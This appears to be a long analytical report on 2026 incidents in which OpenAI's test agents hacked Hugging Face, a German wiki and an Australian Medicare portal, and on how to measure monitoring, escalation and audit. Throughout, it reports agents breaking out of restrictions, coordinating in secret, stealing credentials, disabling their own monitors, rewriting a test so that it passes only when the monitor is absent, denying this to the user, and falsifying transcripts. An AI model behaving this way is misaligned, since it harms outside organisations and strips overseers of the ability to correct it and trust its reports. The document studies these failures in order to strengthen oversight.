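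According to the published account of the 27 June decision, the staff investigated the alert, found its cause and judged that it was tolerable, without any manager ordering them to ignore a rule. This looks closer to the conduct of the control staff at Société Générale, who considered a strange trade dealt with once they had an explanation for it, than to an override.

Information was also lost between the two alerts. The people who investigated on 27 June knew about the message board, but eight days later, according to OpenAI, neither its existence nor its importance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. They knew that a software service had been compromised, but not that agents had been using it to work together for weeks.

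They then made a local repair, in Reason's sense. It removed a particular flaw and, as a side effect, wiped the message board, so both problems briefly seemed to be gone. But the same kind of agent went back to the same kind of test and soon found other flaws.

The tests also kept giving agents a reason to look for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, states that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wells Fargo had made a similar mistake when it dismissed employees for opening false accounts but kept the sales goals that they could not meet honestly. The comparison is loose, since agents don't fear for their jobs, but in both cases the fix didn't remove the reason to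 cheat.

### What happened between the last alert and the shutdown

An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own network came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents had continued to gain access there after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

The alert came late but was still worth acting on quickly, because much of the most serious damage inside OpenAI happened during those hours. By 14:43 agents had started reading stored secrets, eventually 956 of them, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. They then gained administrator control of a group of research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

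OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the 19 July alert and someone had seen the alert at once, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents read the secrets.

The rule might have made more difference on 27 June. Staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have called the alert false. They now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas before they needed one to stop it. This means they will interrupt some harmless work. If that happens often, they may start to dismiss alerts too readily, much as the operators at Texas City got used to an alarm that was active during repeated start-ups.

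### How much depended on hindsight

OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the breach. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. GAO would call the lack of such rules a deficiency in design. OpenAI also says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, which may be why people who each saw part of the problem did not see it as their responsibility.

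OpenAI's defence is that the meaning of the early signals is clearer now than it was then. In its technical report, it wrote that with the benefit of hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which concedes that staff made a mistake and not just that another decision was possible. State attorneys general had already told OpenAI to keep its records by then, so it had good reason to choose its words carefully.

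The defence is strongest for 27 June because OpenAI had told these agents to hack, so an alert about hacking could easily look like a sign that the test was working. To judge the decision fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts came from tests that ended harmlessly.

In late May, the team could see that agents were reaching the internet from places where OpenAI had forbidden it. Nobody could have predicted from this that agents would attack Hugging Face in July. But the team did not need to predict the attack to see that the restriction had failed, and an organisation that relies on a restriction needs to know when it fails.

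The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to excuse. Staff had already found unauthorised accounts and evidence that agents had taken control of a service. They knew the agents could defeat at least one control in the test environment, and their only evidence that the other controls would hold was two days of repairs. Waiting to find out why the agents had taken control of the service would have delayed some tests, but for much less time than OpenAI's later hold on its largest planned training run.

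Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Forlini reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their investigation did not cover the warnings of May and June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled those warnings.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which did not cover these tests at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It worked this out afterwards, using a monitor it had improved with what it learned from the incident, so the system might do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour. More importantly, OpenAI already had warnings 14 days and six days before the breach. Another alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the tests.

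### The German wiki

Agents had been active outside OpenAI before July. On 24 May they began writing on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They left roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, using the site to share answers to tasks and to coordinate, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The control was an outsider, a volunteer moderator who noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages.

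Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, browsing as a person would. The agents stopped editing the next day. The timing is circumstantial evidence that someone at OpenAI had found out about the editing and stopped it.

The public learned of the episode on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction of the deleted pages. That was 103 days after the first post and 75 days after the visits from OpenAI's network. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

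Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but as Fortune describes the exchange, that doesn't fully answer the allegation, which was about executives. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki posts. The employees' account remains unproven, since they spoke anonymously.

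OpenAI says it had treated misalignment, meaning model behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, largely as a research matter and reported it in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which it had a conventional response procedure. How staff classified an event therefore affected who heard about it and when. For example, the software flaw that staff found on 5 July fitted a familiar category, and the software's developer heard about it within a day.

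Labelling the wiki posts as research may have caused problems inside OpenAI too. If people at OpenAI had seen the wiki by 21 June, they knew six days before the 27 June alert that the company's agents were communicating without permission and affecting an outside website. The on-call staff might have judged the alert differently if they had known this.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

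Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath of the breach using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later.

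An email reporting the weakness was sent at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an address where the public can report security problems. Agency staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

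That announcement came 97 days after the breach, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. The government was responsible for the last 14, some of which went on confirming what had happened. But nine days is a long time for such news to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. The agency had a working channel for warnings, and someone checked it every day, but the report of an unprecedented breach came in through the same inbox as ordinary tip-offs.

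OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the incident, then knew about it for another 29 days without telling the victim. Better monitoring would shorten the first period but not the second, which was a failure of escalation or disclosure and needs a different remedy.

### The three incidents side by side

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside harm | 11 July | 24 May | 19 June |
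| First known awareness inside OpenAI | About 26 May, of the agents' earlier activity | Probably by 21 June | By 12 August |
| Who first noticed the harm | Hugging Face | A wiki moderator | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's role becomes public | 21 July | 4 September | 24 September |
| **Lag from harm to publicity about OpenAI's role** | 10 days | 103 days | 97 days |

Only the Hugging Face breach clearly follows the expected order of breakdown, warning and harm, and even there the order depends on what counts as harm. Agents used strangers' exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site on 13 May and again on 26 May. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July breach. If we count these intrusions, or the wiki posts, harm to outsiders began before the earliest warning that OpenAI has described, and the company as a whole looks more like Wells Fargo.

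The three incidents overlapped, which is the strongest reason to think that OpenAI's problem was organisational. When staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June, OpenAI's agents had already spent four weeks posting on the wiki and had broken into the Medicare portal. Nobody connected these facts, and OpenAI may not have known about the Medicare break-in at the time.

The long delays before the incidents became public do not measure how long OpenAI had to prevent harm. The wiki posts had ended by 22 June, and the agent had already copied the Medicare data. An earlier announcement could still have helped other organisations look for similar intrusions, and would have given Hugging Face a reason to be on guard.

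According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring during two internal tasks, and it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

### Incidents at other companies, and the ones nobody has reported

Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that both companies made these disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The disclosures make it less likely that the problem was unique to OpenAI.

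The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor guide to how good its controls are. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through billions of runs after the Hugging Face attack. Suppose two companies each had ten incidents. One searched its records thoroughly and found eight, while the other barely searched and found one. If both published everything they found, the more careful company would look eight times as bad. A company that disclosed nothing might have sound controls, poor detection, or a policy of keeping quiet.

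These cases have the same selection problem as the bank failures and industrial accidents. Nobody outside the companies knows how often staff notice forbidden activity by agents, let a test continue and see no harm result. If this happens every week, the decision of 27 June was an ordinary one with an unlucky result, although so many warnings would be a separate reason for the company to worry. If it is rare, the alert was a strong signal. The published cases therefore support only the weak claim.

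### Investigations in the United States

OpenAI quickly came under pressure after its admission on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details. US lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage.

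By 4 August, two weeks after the admission, the attorneys general of 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the last week of August. On 1 October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced another subpoena as part of a broader investigation into the security risks of OpenAI's models (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*).

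These are demands for evidence, not findings that OpenAI broke the law. But if they yield internal records like those the Senate investigators had for JPMorgan, state investigators could check what the team that saw the agents in May told others, and what the on-call staff knew on 27 June.

### Australia's response

Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. He called the incident "unacceptable", and three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). His main complaint was that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

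The government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review. It also plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the case for it. The known harm was small, so politicians seem to have reacted more to how Australia found out, and to what the agent might have reached, than to what it took.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

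The European Commission, the EU's executive body, was already looking into the wiki posts by 7 September. A spokesperson said it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). By mid-October the Commission's AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

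Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

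Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents broke out during tests inside the companies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have little power over the controls that failed, because OpenAI was using them on unreleased models.

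## How to tell whether AI monitoring still works

The investigations into OpenAI began only after its agents had hacked other organisations' computers. A company can find out much earlier whether its monitoring works by measuring each step between an agent's misbehaviour and a person's decision to stop it.

### Four steps that must all work

Monitoring stops a dangerous run only if a monitor examines the run, the monitor raises an alert, a person judges the alert correctly, and someone stops the run in time. Suppose a company's monitor examines 95% of runs and raises an alert on 80% of the dangerous ones it examines. Staff judge half of those alerts correctly, and they stop the run in time in 90% of those cases. The chance of stopping a dangerous run is then 34% (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9).

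| Improvement | Chance of stopping a dangerous run |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Coverage rises from 95% to 100% | 36% |
| Timely stops rise from 90% to 100% | 38% |
| Detection rises from 80% to 95% | 41% |
| Correct judgement rises from 50% to 90% | 62% |

A better monitor helps little here, because staff still misjudge half of the alerts. A single failed step lets the dangerous run continue, whereas in the earlier barrier calculation harm occurred only if every barrier failed.

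The multiplication is exact if the company measures each figure only among dangerous runs that have passed the earlier steps. But it will probably measure the steps separately, and multiplying the results then assumes that the steps are independent. If half of all dangerous runs fall in the 5% that the monitor never examines, the chance of stopping one is 18% instead of 34%.

The assumption can also make monitoring look worse than it is. Suppose half of the dangerous runs are blatant and half subtle. The monitor detects all the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones, and staff correctly judge 90% of the blatant alerts and 10% of the subtle ones. The averages are still 80% and 50%, but the company stops 41% of dangerous runs, because the cases that are easy to detect are also easy to judge. The company should report results separately for each kind of misbehaviour, because it stops 77% of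 the blatant runs but only 5% of the subtle ones.

### Seven things to measure

The table lists seven leading indicators, which can be measured before any harm occurs. The suggested intervals may be too long for a company that changes its models every few weeks. Like the lower tiers of the oil industry's indicators, these are easier to manipulate than a count of disasters.

| Measure | What to count | How often |
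|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Runs that a monitor examined, as a share of all runs in which an agent could use tools | Daily, and before any new kind of run starts |
| Detection rate | Planted test cases that produced an alert | Weekly, with a larger set for each new model or monitor |
| Time from alert to decision | Minutes until a named person decides to stop the run or let it continue | For every severe alert |
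| Alerts closed without investigation | Closed alerts with no evidence beyond the agent's or user's explanation | Monthly, from a random sample |
| Exceptions granted | Runs with permission to skip a monitor or limit, and how long the permission lasts | Monthly |
| Overdue fixes | Known weaknesses past their deadline, and the age of the oldest | Weekly |
| Stop drills | Drills in which the run really ended, and how long that took | Quarterly, sometimes at night |

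### What 99.9% coverage left out

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored more than 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. Four months later, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests attacked Hugging Face. They were running without these monitors because OpenAI had not extended the monitoring to those tests. The 99.9% figure covered only coding traffic, so leaving the tests unmonitored did not lower it.

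A coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing which runs the company left out of the total. Those runs may also be unusually dangerous. In a very difficult hacking test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. If a company monitors 99% of its runs and the other 1% are 100 times as likely to go wrong, about half of the misbehaviour happens in the unmonitored runs. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary research, since the hundredfold figure comes from that one test.

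The total should come from records independent of the monitor, such as the company's computing bills. If it comes from the monitor's own log, a run the monitor never examined will be missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

Agents can also start work that nobody has counted. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI has seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. A count of agents would show complete coverage in such a case, but a count that included everything they launched would show the gap. OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short of this requirement.

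OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Tests of weaker models can still fall outside that rule, although OpenAI says it aims to cover all work in which a model is connected to tools.

A system that can examine a run also can't always stop it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, divides customers' requests into three groups. The system can monitor and automatically block some conversations, can only send alerts about others, and does not cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface, though other safety checks apply there. If the three groups made up 60%, 25% and 15% of a customer's requests, the customer could truthfully report 85% coverage, but the system could automatically stop only 60%.

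### What planted tests can prove

Nobody can calculate a monitor's detection rate from real incidents alone, because the incidents it missed may never be discovered. OpenAI reported in March that its monitor had flagged everything employees had reported. This is weak evidence about subtle misbehaviour, since employees report only what they notice. A company can estimate the rate by planting cases of known misbehaviour among ordinary runs and counting how many produce an alert.

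A monitor that catches every planted case in a test may still miss similar cases later. If it misses a share *p* of such cases, the chance that it catches all *n* in the test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three: if a monitor misses none of *n* planted cases, its miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A company needs 30 cases without a miss to put the rate below about 10%, and 300 to put it below about 1%.

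The shortcut is too rough for very small numbers, but the exact formula still works. On 6 July, the software service that OpenAI had just rebuilt refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. Three refusals in a row rule out only failure rates above 63%. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through the same service.

If the monitor misses some cases, the company needs a large enough set of cases to notice a change in the detection rate. A monitor that catches 80 out of 100 could have a true detection rate from about 72% to 88%. If it caught 70 out of 100 the next month, the fall could easily be due to chance. A fall from 80% to 70% between two sets of 400 would be strong evidence that detection had become worse.

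The rule of three also holds only if the planted cases are independent and resemble real misbehaviour. Three hundred versions of one trick are closer to a single test than to three hundred separate ones. In the letter-search experiment described earlier, students who practised on one planted letter got no better at finding the other. Similarly, engineers who tune a monitor on familiar tests may not make it better at catching other kinds of misbehaviour. A company could reduce this risk by keeping some kinds of test secret from those engineers.

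Planted cases cannot cover misbehaviour that nobody has imagined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

A planted case should count as detected only if the alert reaches a person. Zorz describes how an OpenAI agent misread an instruction not to post messages and suppressed the alerts about its own work. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. An engineer who calculated the detection rate from the monitor's log would have seen nothing wrong.

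In another case, an agent removed a monitor while copying a design from existing code. It also replaced an automatic test that checked for the monitor with one that passed only if the monitor was absent. When the user asked, the agent denied removing the monitor. Agents should therefore not be able to edit the tests that check whether they are being monitored.

### Replaying old incidents

Another test is to apply a monitor to the records of a past incident. OpenAI did this for the Hugging Face attack and found that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is good evidence that the coverage gap mattered, but weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had improved it with hindsight. The alert might also have come too late for a customer of Modal, another cloud platform, because agents had taken control of the customer's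 application about 44 hours before they obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face.

OpenAI had used a similar method with the model built for long tasks. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. According to OpenAI, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was low-severity. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, so the replay mainly shows that it had fixed known weaknesses.

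A fairer test would use the monitor as it existed before the incident. A company could also reserve some incidents for testing and keep them from the engineers who improve the monitor. Either way, a replay shows only whether an alert would have appeared, not how staff would have responded.

### When nearly every alert is false

Suppose a company runs agents 100,000 times a day, one of those runs is seriously dangerous, and the monitor catches 80% of dangerous runs but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Staff receive about 100 false alerts a day and a real one on about four days out of five, so only about one alert in 126 is real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 25 hours of staff time a day.

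A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a useless measure of judgement, and the company should instead measure how often staff correctly judge real or planted cases. It should plant these cases throughout the year, because staff may do better than usual if many are planted during one annual test, just as radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancers were more common.

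The company may stop more dangerous runs with a less sensitive monitor. Suppose its engineers lower the sensitivity, which cuts false alerts from 100 a day to 10 but also cuts detection from 80% to 70%. If staff then have time to judge 90% of the real alerts correctly, the chance of stopping a dangerous run rises from 34% to 54%. But if staff don't judge alerts any better when there are fewer of them, the change makes the company less safe.

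A rising share of alerts closed without investigation can be an early sign that staff have too many to handle. An alert should count as investigated only if staff checked the records of what the agent did before accepting its account. Control staff at Société Générale closed many alerts after accepting Kerviel's explanations, and the agent that denied removing its monitor could have misled someone in the same way.

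This count can also look good when reviewers make poor decisions. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated the alert, correctly identified the test that had caused it and let the test continue. To catch such mistakes, a second reviewer could examine a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The company could then count how often the second reviewer would have stopped the run.

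### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rule, staff must pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. If, for example, pausing a run costs $5,000 in lost work and ignoring a real danger costs $5 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 0.1%. About 0.8% of alerts were real in the earlier example, so pausing for every alert would be worth the cost, even though more than 99% of the pauses would be unnecessary. But the company would have to pause about 100 runs a day, and staff might start looking for ways around the rule.

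OpenAI avoids much of this burden by applying the rule only to the most severe alerts, so the ratings matter a great deal. It immediately pages its security team only for alerts with the highest rating, and neither case in which agents weakened their own monitoring received that rating. A company could report fast responses to alerts rated severe while serious cases waited in a slower queue. It should also count how often staff lower an alert's rating and how often a low-rated alert later turns out to be serious.

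The 30 minutes allowed for a pause start when staff receive the page. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor identifying concerning activity, so an hour could pass between detection and a pause even if everyone meets their targets. On 11 July, agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers and posted its credentials on their message board 26 minutes later. To prevent that post, OpenAI would have needed to act on an earlier sign or stop the agents automatically.

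OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody responds to an alert. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. This would be faster, but a faulty monitor could then stop a lot of useful work.

Companies should check how long the slowest decisions take as well as the median. If staff decide nine alerts in 10 minutes each and leave the tenth for 10 hours, the median is still 10 minutes. A very short decision time may also be a bad sign, because the quickest way to decide is to dismiss the alert without reading it.

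### Exceptions, fixes and drills

An exception may be reasonable, for example when a monitor interferes with an experiment, but temporary exceptions can become permanent. NASA imposed a launch restriction and then waived it for every flight that followed. The company should give each exception an expiry date and record who approved it. It should also record any change to a monitor's alert threshold, since a new risk model at JPMorgan had much the same effect as doubling a limit.

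The number of exceptions can be low because the monitoring requirement does not cover some runs. If the requirement did not cover OpenAI's July tests, for example, no one needed an exception to run them without a monitor. The number of exceptions is therefore useful only alongside a coverage figure that includes every kind of run.

The number of overdue fixes shows whether a company acts on problems it already knows about. But staff can keep the count low by extending deadlines or closing a fix before anyone has tested it, much as workers at Texas City could close a work order without making the repair. OpenAI rebuilt its compromised service within about a day, so the count would have been zero when the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. It would have been more useful if OpenAI had also listed the unanswered question of why agents had taken control of the service.

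A stop drill tests whether someone has the authority, tools and willingness to end a run. The drill should end only when there is evidence that the run has stopped. OpenAI warns developers that a reported pause confirms only that its system has registered a block. The agent may still be working, and the block does not undo its earlier actions.

Drills are misleading if they are too easy. An employee who stops a small test run at an expected time may not stop an expensive training run at 3 a.m. A realistic drill would give staff an ambiguous alert, like the one on 27 June, and let them decide whether to stop the run.

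OpenAI is developing tools that would let responders stop every test of a given type across the company. It is also adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. These could make drills easier to run and more frequent, but automated probes cannot show whether a tired employee would be willing to stop a colleague's experiment.

### How far the comparison with banks and refineries holds

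Kerviel hid his bets for more than two years, and operators at Texas City overfilled the tower in most start-ups over five years. AI agents can do a great deal in less time than a meeting takes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt of METR and Redwood Research, 2026) dates the 70,000 messages on the agents' board to 8–13 July, an average of about nine a minute.

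At that speed, a monthly audit would help find weak controls but not interrupt an attack. Even continuous monitoring can be too slow. OpenAI tells developers that its system reviews actions separately from carrying them out, so an action may be complete before the system identifies a problem. This strengthens the case for preventive controls, such as keeping agents off the internet. Measuring detection and response indicates how much protection remains if those controls fail.

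AI agents can sometimes alter the systems that monitor them. A broken pressure gauge cannot change its maintenance schedule, and Kerviel entered false trades and deceived his colleagues but did not remove the checks on his work. Agents may alter their monitoring without aiming to escape oversight. According to ABC News, OpenAI thinks "benign" over-persistence could explain the two cases in which agents weakened their monitoring. The motive matters for predicting what a model will do next, but people who rely on the alerts lose them whatever the motive.

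Agents can also interfere with the records that investigators need. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scoring system, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring systems and monitors ultimately use. Both statements could be true if the two groups examined different copies of the records. A company could settle such questions more easily by keeping a separate copy that agents cannot change.

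AI companies may replace a model within months, whereas refineries often use the same equipment for decades. A detection rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor, especially if the monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has measured how well its models can deliberately control this reasoning. A low score is reassuring because it suggests the model cannot easily disguise its plans.

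Training can change how much a model's reasoning reveals about its behavior. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning while still behaving badly. OpenAI accidentally graded several models' reasoning during training. It found no clear evidence that the reasoning became less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that were harder to measure. It still expects that enough training of this kind would make monitoring less effective. Companies should therefore repeat planted tests for each model and after any major change to its training or instructions.

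AI systems are much easier to study than banks or refineries in one respect, because companies can record nearly everything an agent reads, writes and does. They can later search those records with a monitor that did not exist when the records were made. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during a six-day investigation. There was no comparable record of what every operator at the Texas City refinery had read and thought.

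Companies can also repeat an event. Zorz reports that OpenAI plans to learn why agents weakened their monitoring by restarting them from the same point and seeing how often they do it again. If 30 out of 100 repetitions ended with a disabled monitor, the original event was not a rare accident. Developers could then change one instruction and compare the results.

These records could help test the strong claim that broken controls make disaster more likely. A company could find every past alert like the one on 27 June, including those from tests that ended harmlessly, and calculate how often serious trouble followed.

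## Audit, staff reports and incident disclosure at AI companies

Only an AI company can count how often its staff let a suspicious test continue, because it holds the records. The team that runs a control is usually the first to see evidence that the control has failed, but it may have a reason to play that evidence down, because fixing the control could delay the team's work. The public is more likely to get an early warning if people outside the team can see the same evidence and take it to someone with the power to act.

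### What internal auditors could check

Internal auditors examine other departments' controls and report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how auditors could do this at companies that build the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Outside evaluators already tested particular models for dangerous abilities, but the researchers found little evidence that anyone independently checked how these companies managed risk as a whole. Outside reviews also largely missed the risks from unreleased models that companies used internally, like the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

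A chief audit executive would write an audit plan for the board to approve. The auditors would work separately from the product and safety teams and would gain nothing from a model's launch. Engineers who moved into audit would have to wait before examining controls they had helped design. JPMorgan had no such separation for its new risk model. The model's creator reported to the business whose risk the model measured.

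Reporting directly to the board matters because managers can filter what they pass upwards. Wells Fargo's board discussed improper sales in 2015 and 2016 without learning how many employees the bank had dismissed over them.

Gomez and colleagues divide the auditors' work into three layers. The example questions here are based on OpenAI's experience.

| What auditors examine | Example question | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
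|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Do tests for dangerous abilities give accurate results? | Fast | High |
| Surrounding systems | Do alerts reach someone who can contain an agent? | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Who can stop a test, and do warnings reach them? | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits are cheap, but they can mislead if auditors do nothing else. Equifax kept written risk registers and incident procedures but left known security flaws unfixed. In June 2026, an auditor who read only OpenAI's incident procedures could have missed that its hacking tests were running without the usual monitors.

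In most industries, internal auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite data showing a major new AI model release roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could be three releases out of date. They suggest more frequent audits after serious incidents and for the fastest-changing risks, since auditing everything every quarter would take too much of engineers' time.

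A rapid review of one urgent problem takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI's auditors had begun one around 26 May, when a team saw agents exchanging messages, they would have finished between 7 and 21 July. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI admitted its part in the breach on 21 July. Audits can uncover a weak control, but they are too slow to replace the decision to stop a dangerous run. Automated, continuous auditing would be faster, but someone would have to check the tools.

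Professional standards entitle internal auditors to all the information they need. At an AI company this could include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which could do great harm if stolen. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors work in time-limited sessions on secure computers, and that only the company's own auditors see the most sensitive material. Auditors who can read the policies but not the incident records would miss failures like the charity's pre-signed cheques, so Gomez and colleagues want such auditors to state that they can offer only limited assurance.

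Internal auditors know the company's systems well, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may hope to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists.

They admit they do not know which arrangement would work best, and that audits could expose secrets and distract safety staff. Their case rests on practice in other industries, where internal audit has a mixed record. Guaranty Trust Bank's UK arm, for example, did not adequately fix a problem its own auditors had found.

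Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assign responsibility for checking how well they manage their most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not require internal audit. OpenAI is a signatory, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for the company to assess each year whether its procedures are adequate. The company "may" seek advice from outside experts, but the framework does not provide for internal audit.

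### A proposal for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's books. These auditors would examine the whole company, including its safety decisions and its use of unreleased models. Even rigorous tests of a single model cannot show whether staff act on alerts.

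They define four levels of assurance by how much auditors can see and how much they must take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, would give auditors more confidential information and a wider view of the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at Level 4, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

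An accurate audit of an AI company may become misleading within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. For example, an auditor could have approved OpenAI's monitoring in March 2026 on the condition that it covered every test in which agents used tools. The approval would have expired when OpenAI ran a hacking test without monitors, provided somebody was checking whether the condition still held.

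The proposal also includes safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard contracts, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body would oversee them under government-approved standards, much as one already does for US accounting firms. US companies that paid their auditor a lot for other services were less likely to report a weakness in their financial controls in time, which suggests that these safeguards are necessary.

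Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain work or influence from it. This is a reason to want evidence that audits prevent failures, but the proposal cannot yet provide any because nobody has carried out audits of this depth.

### Six days at OpenAI

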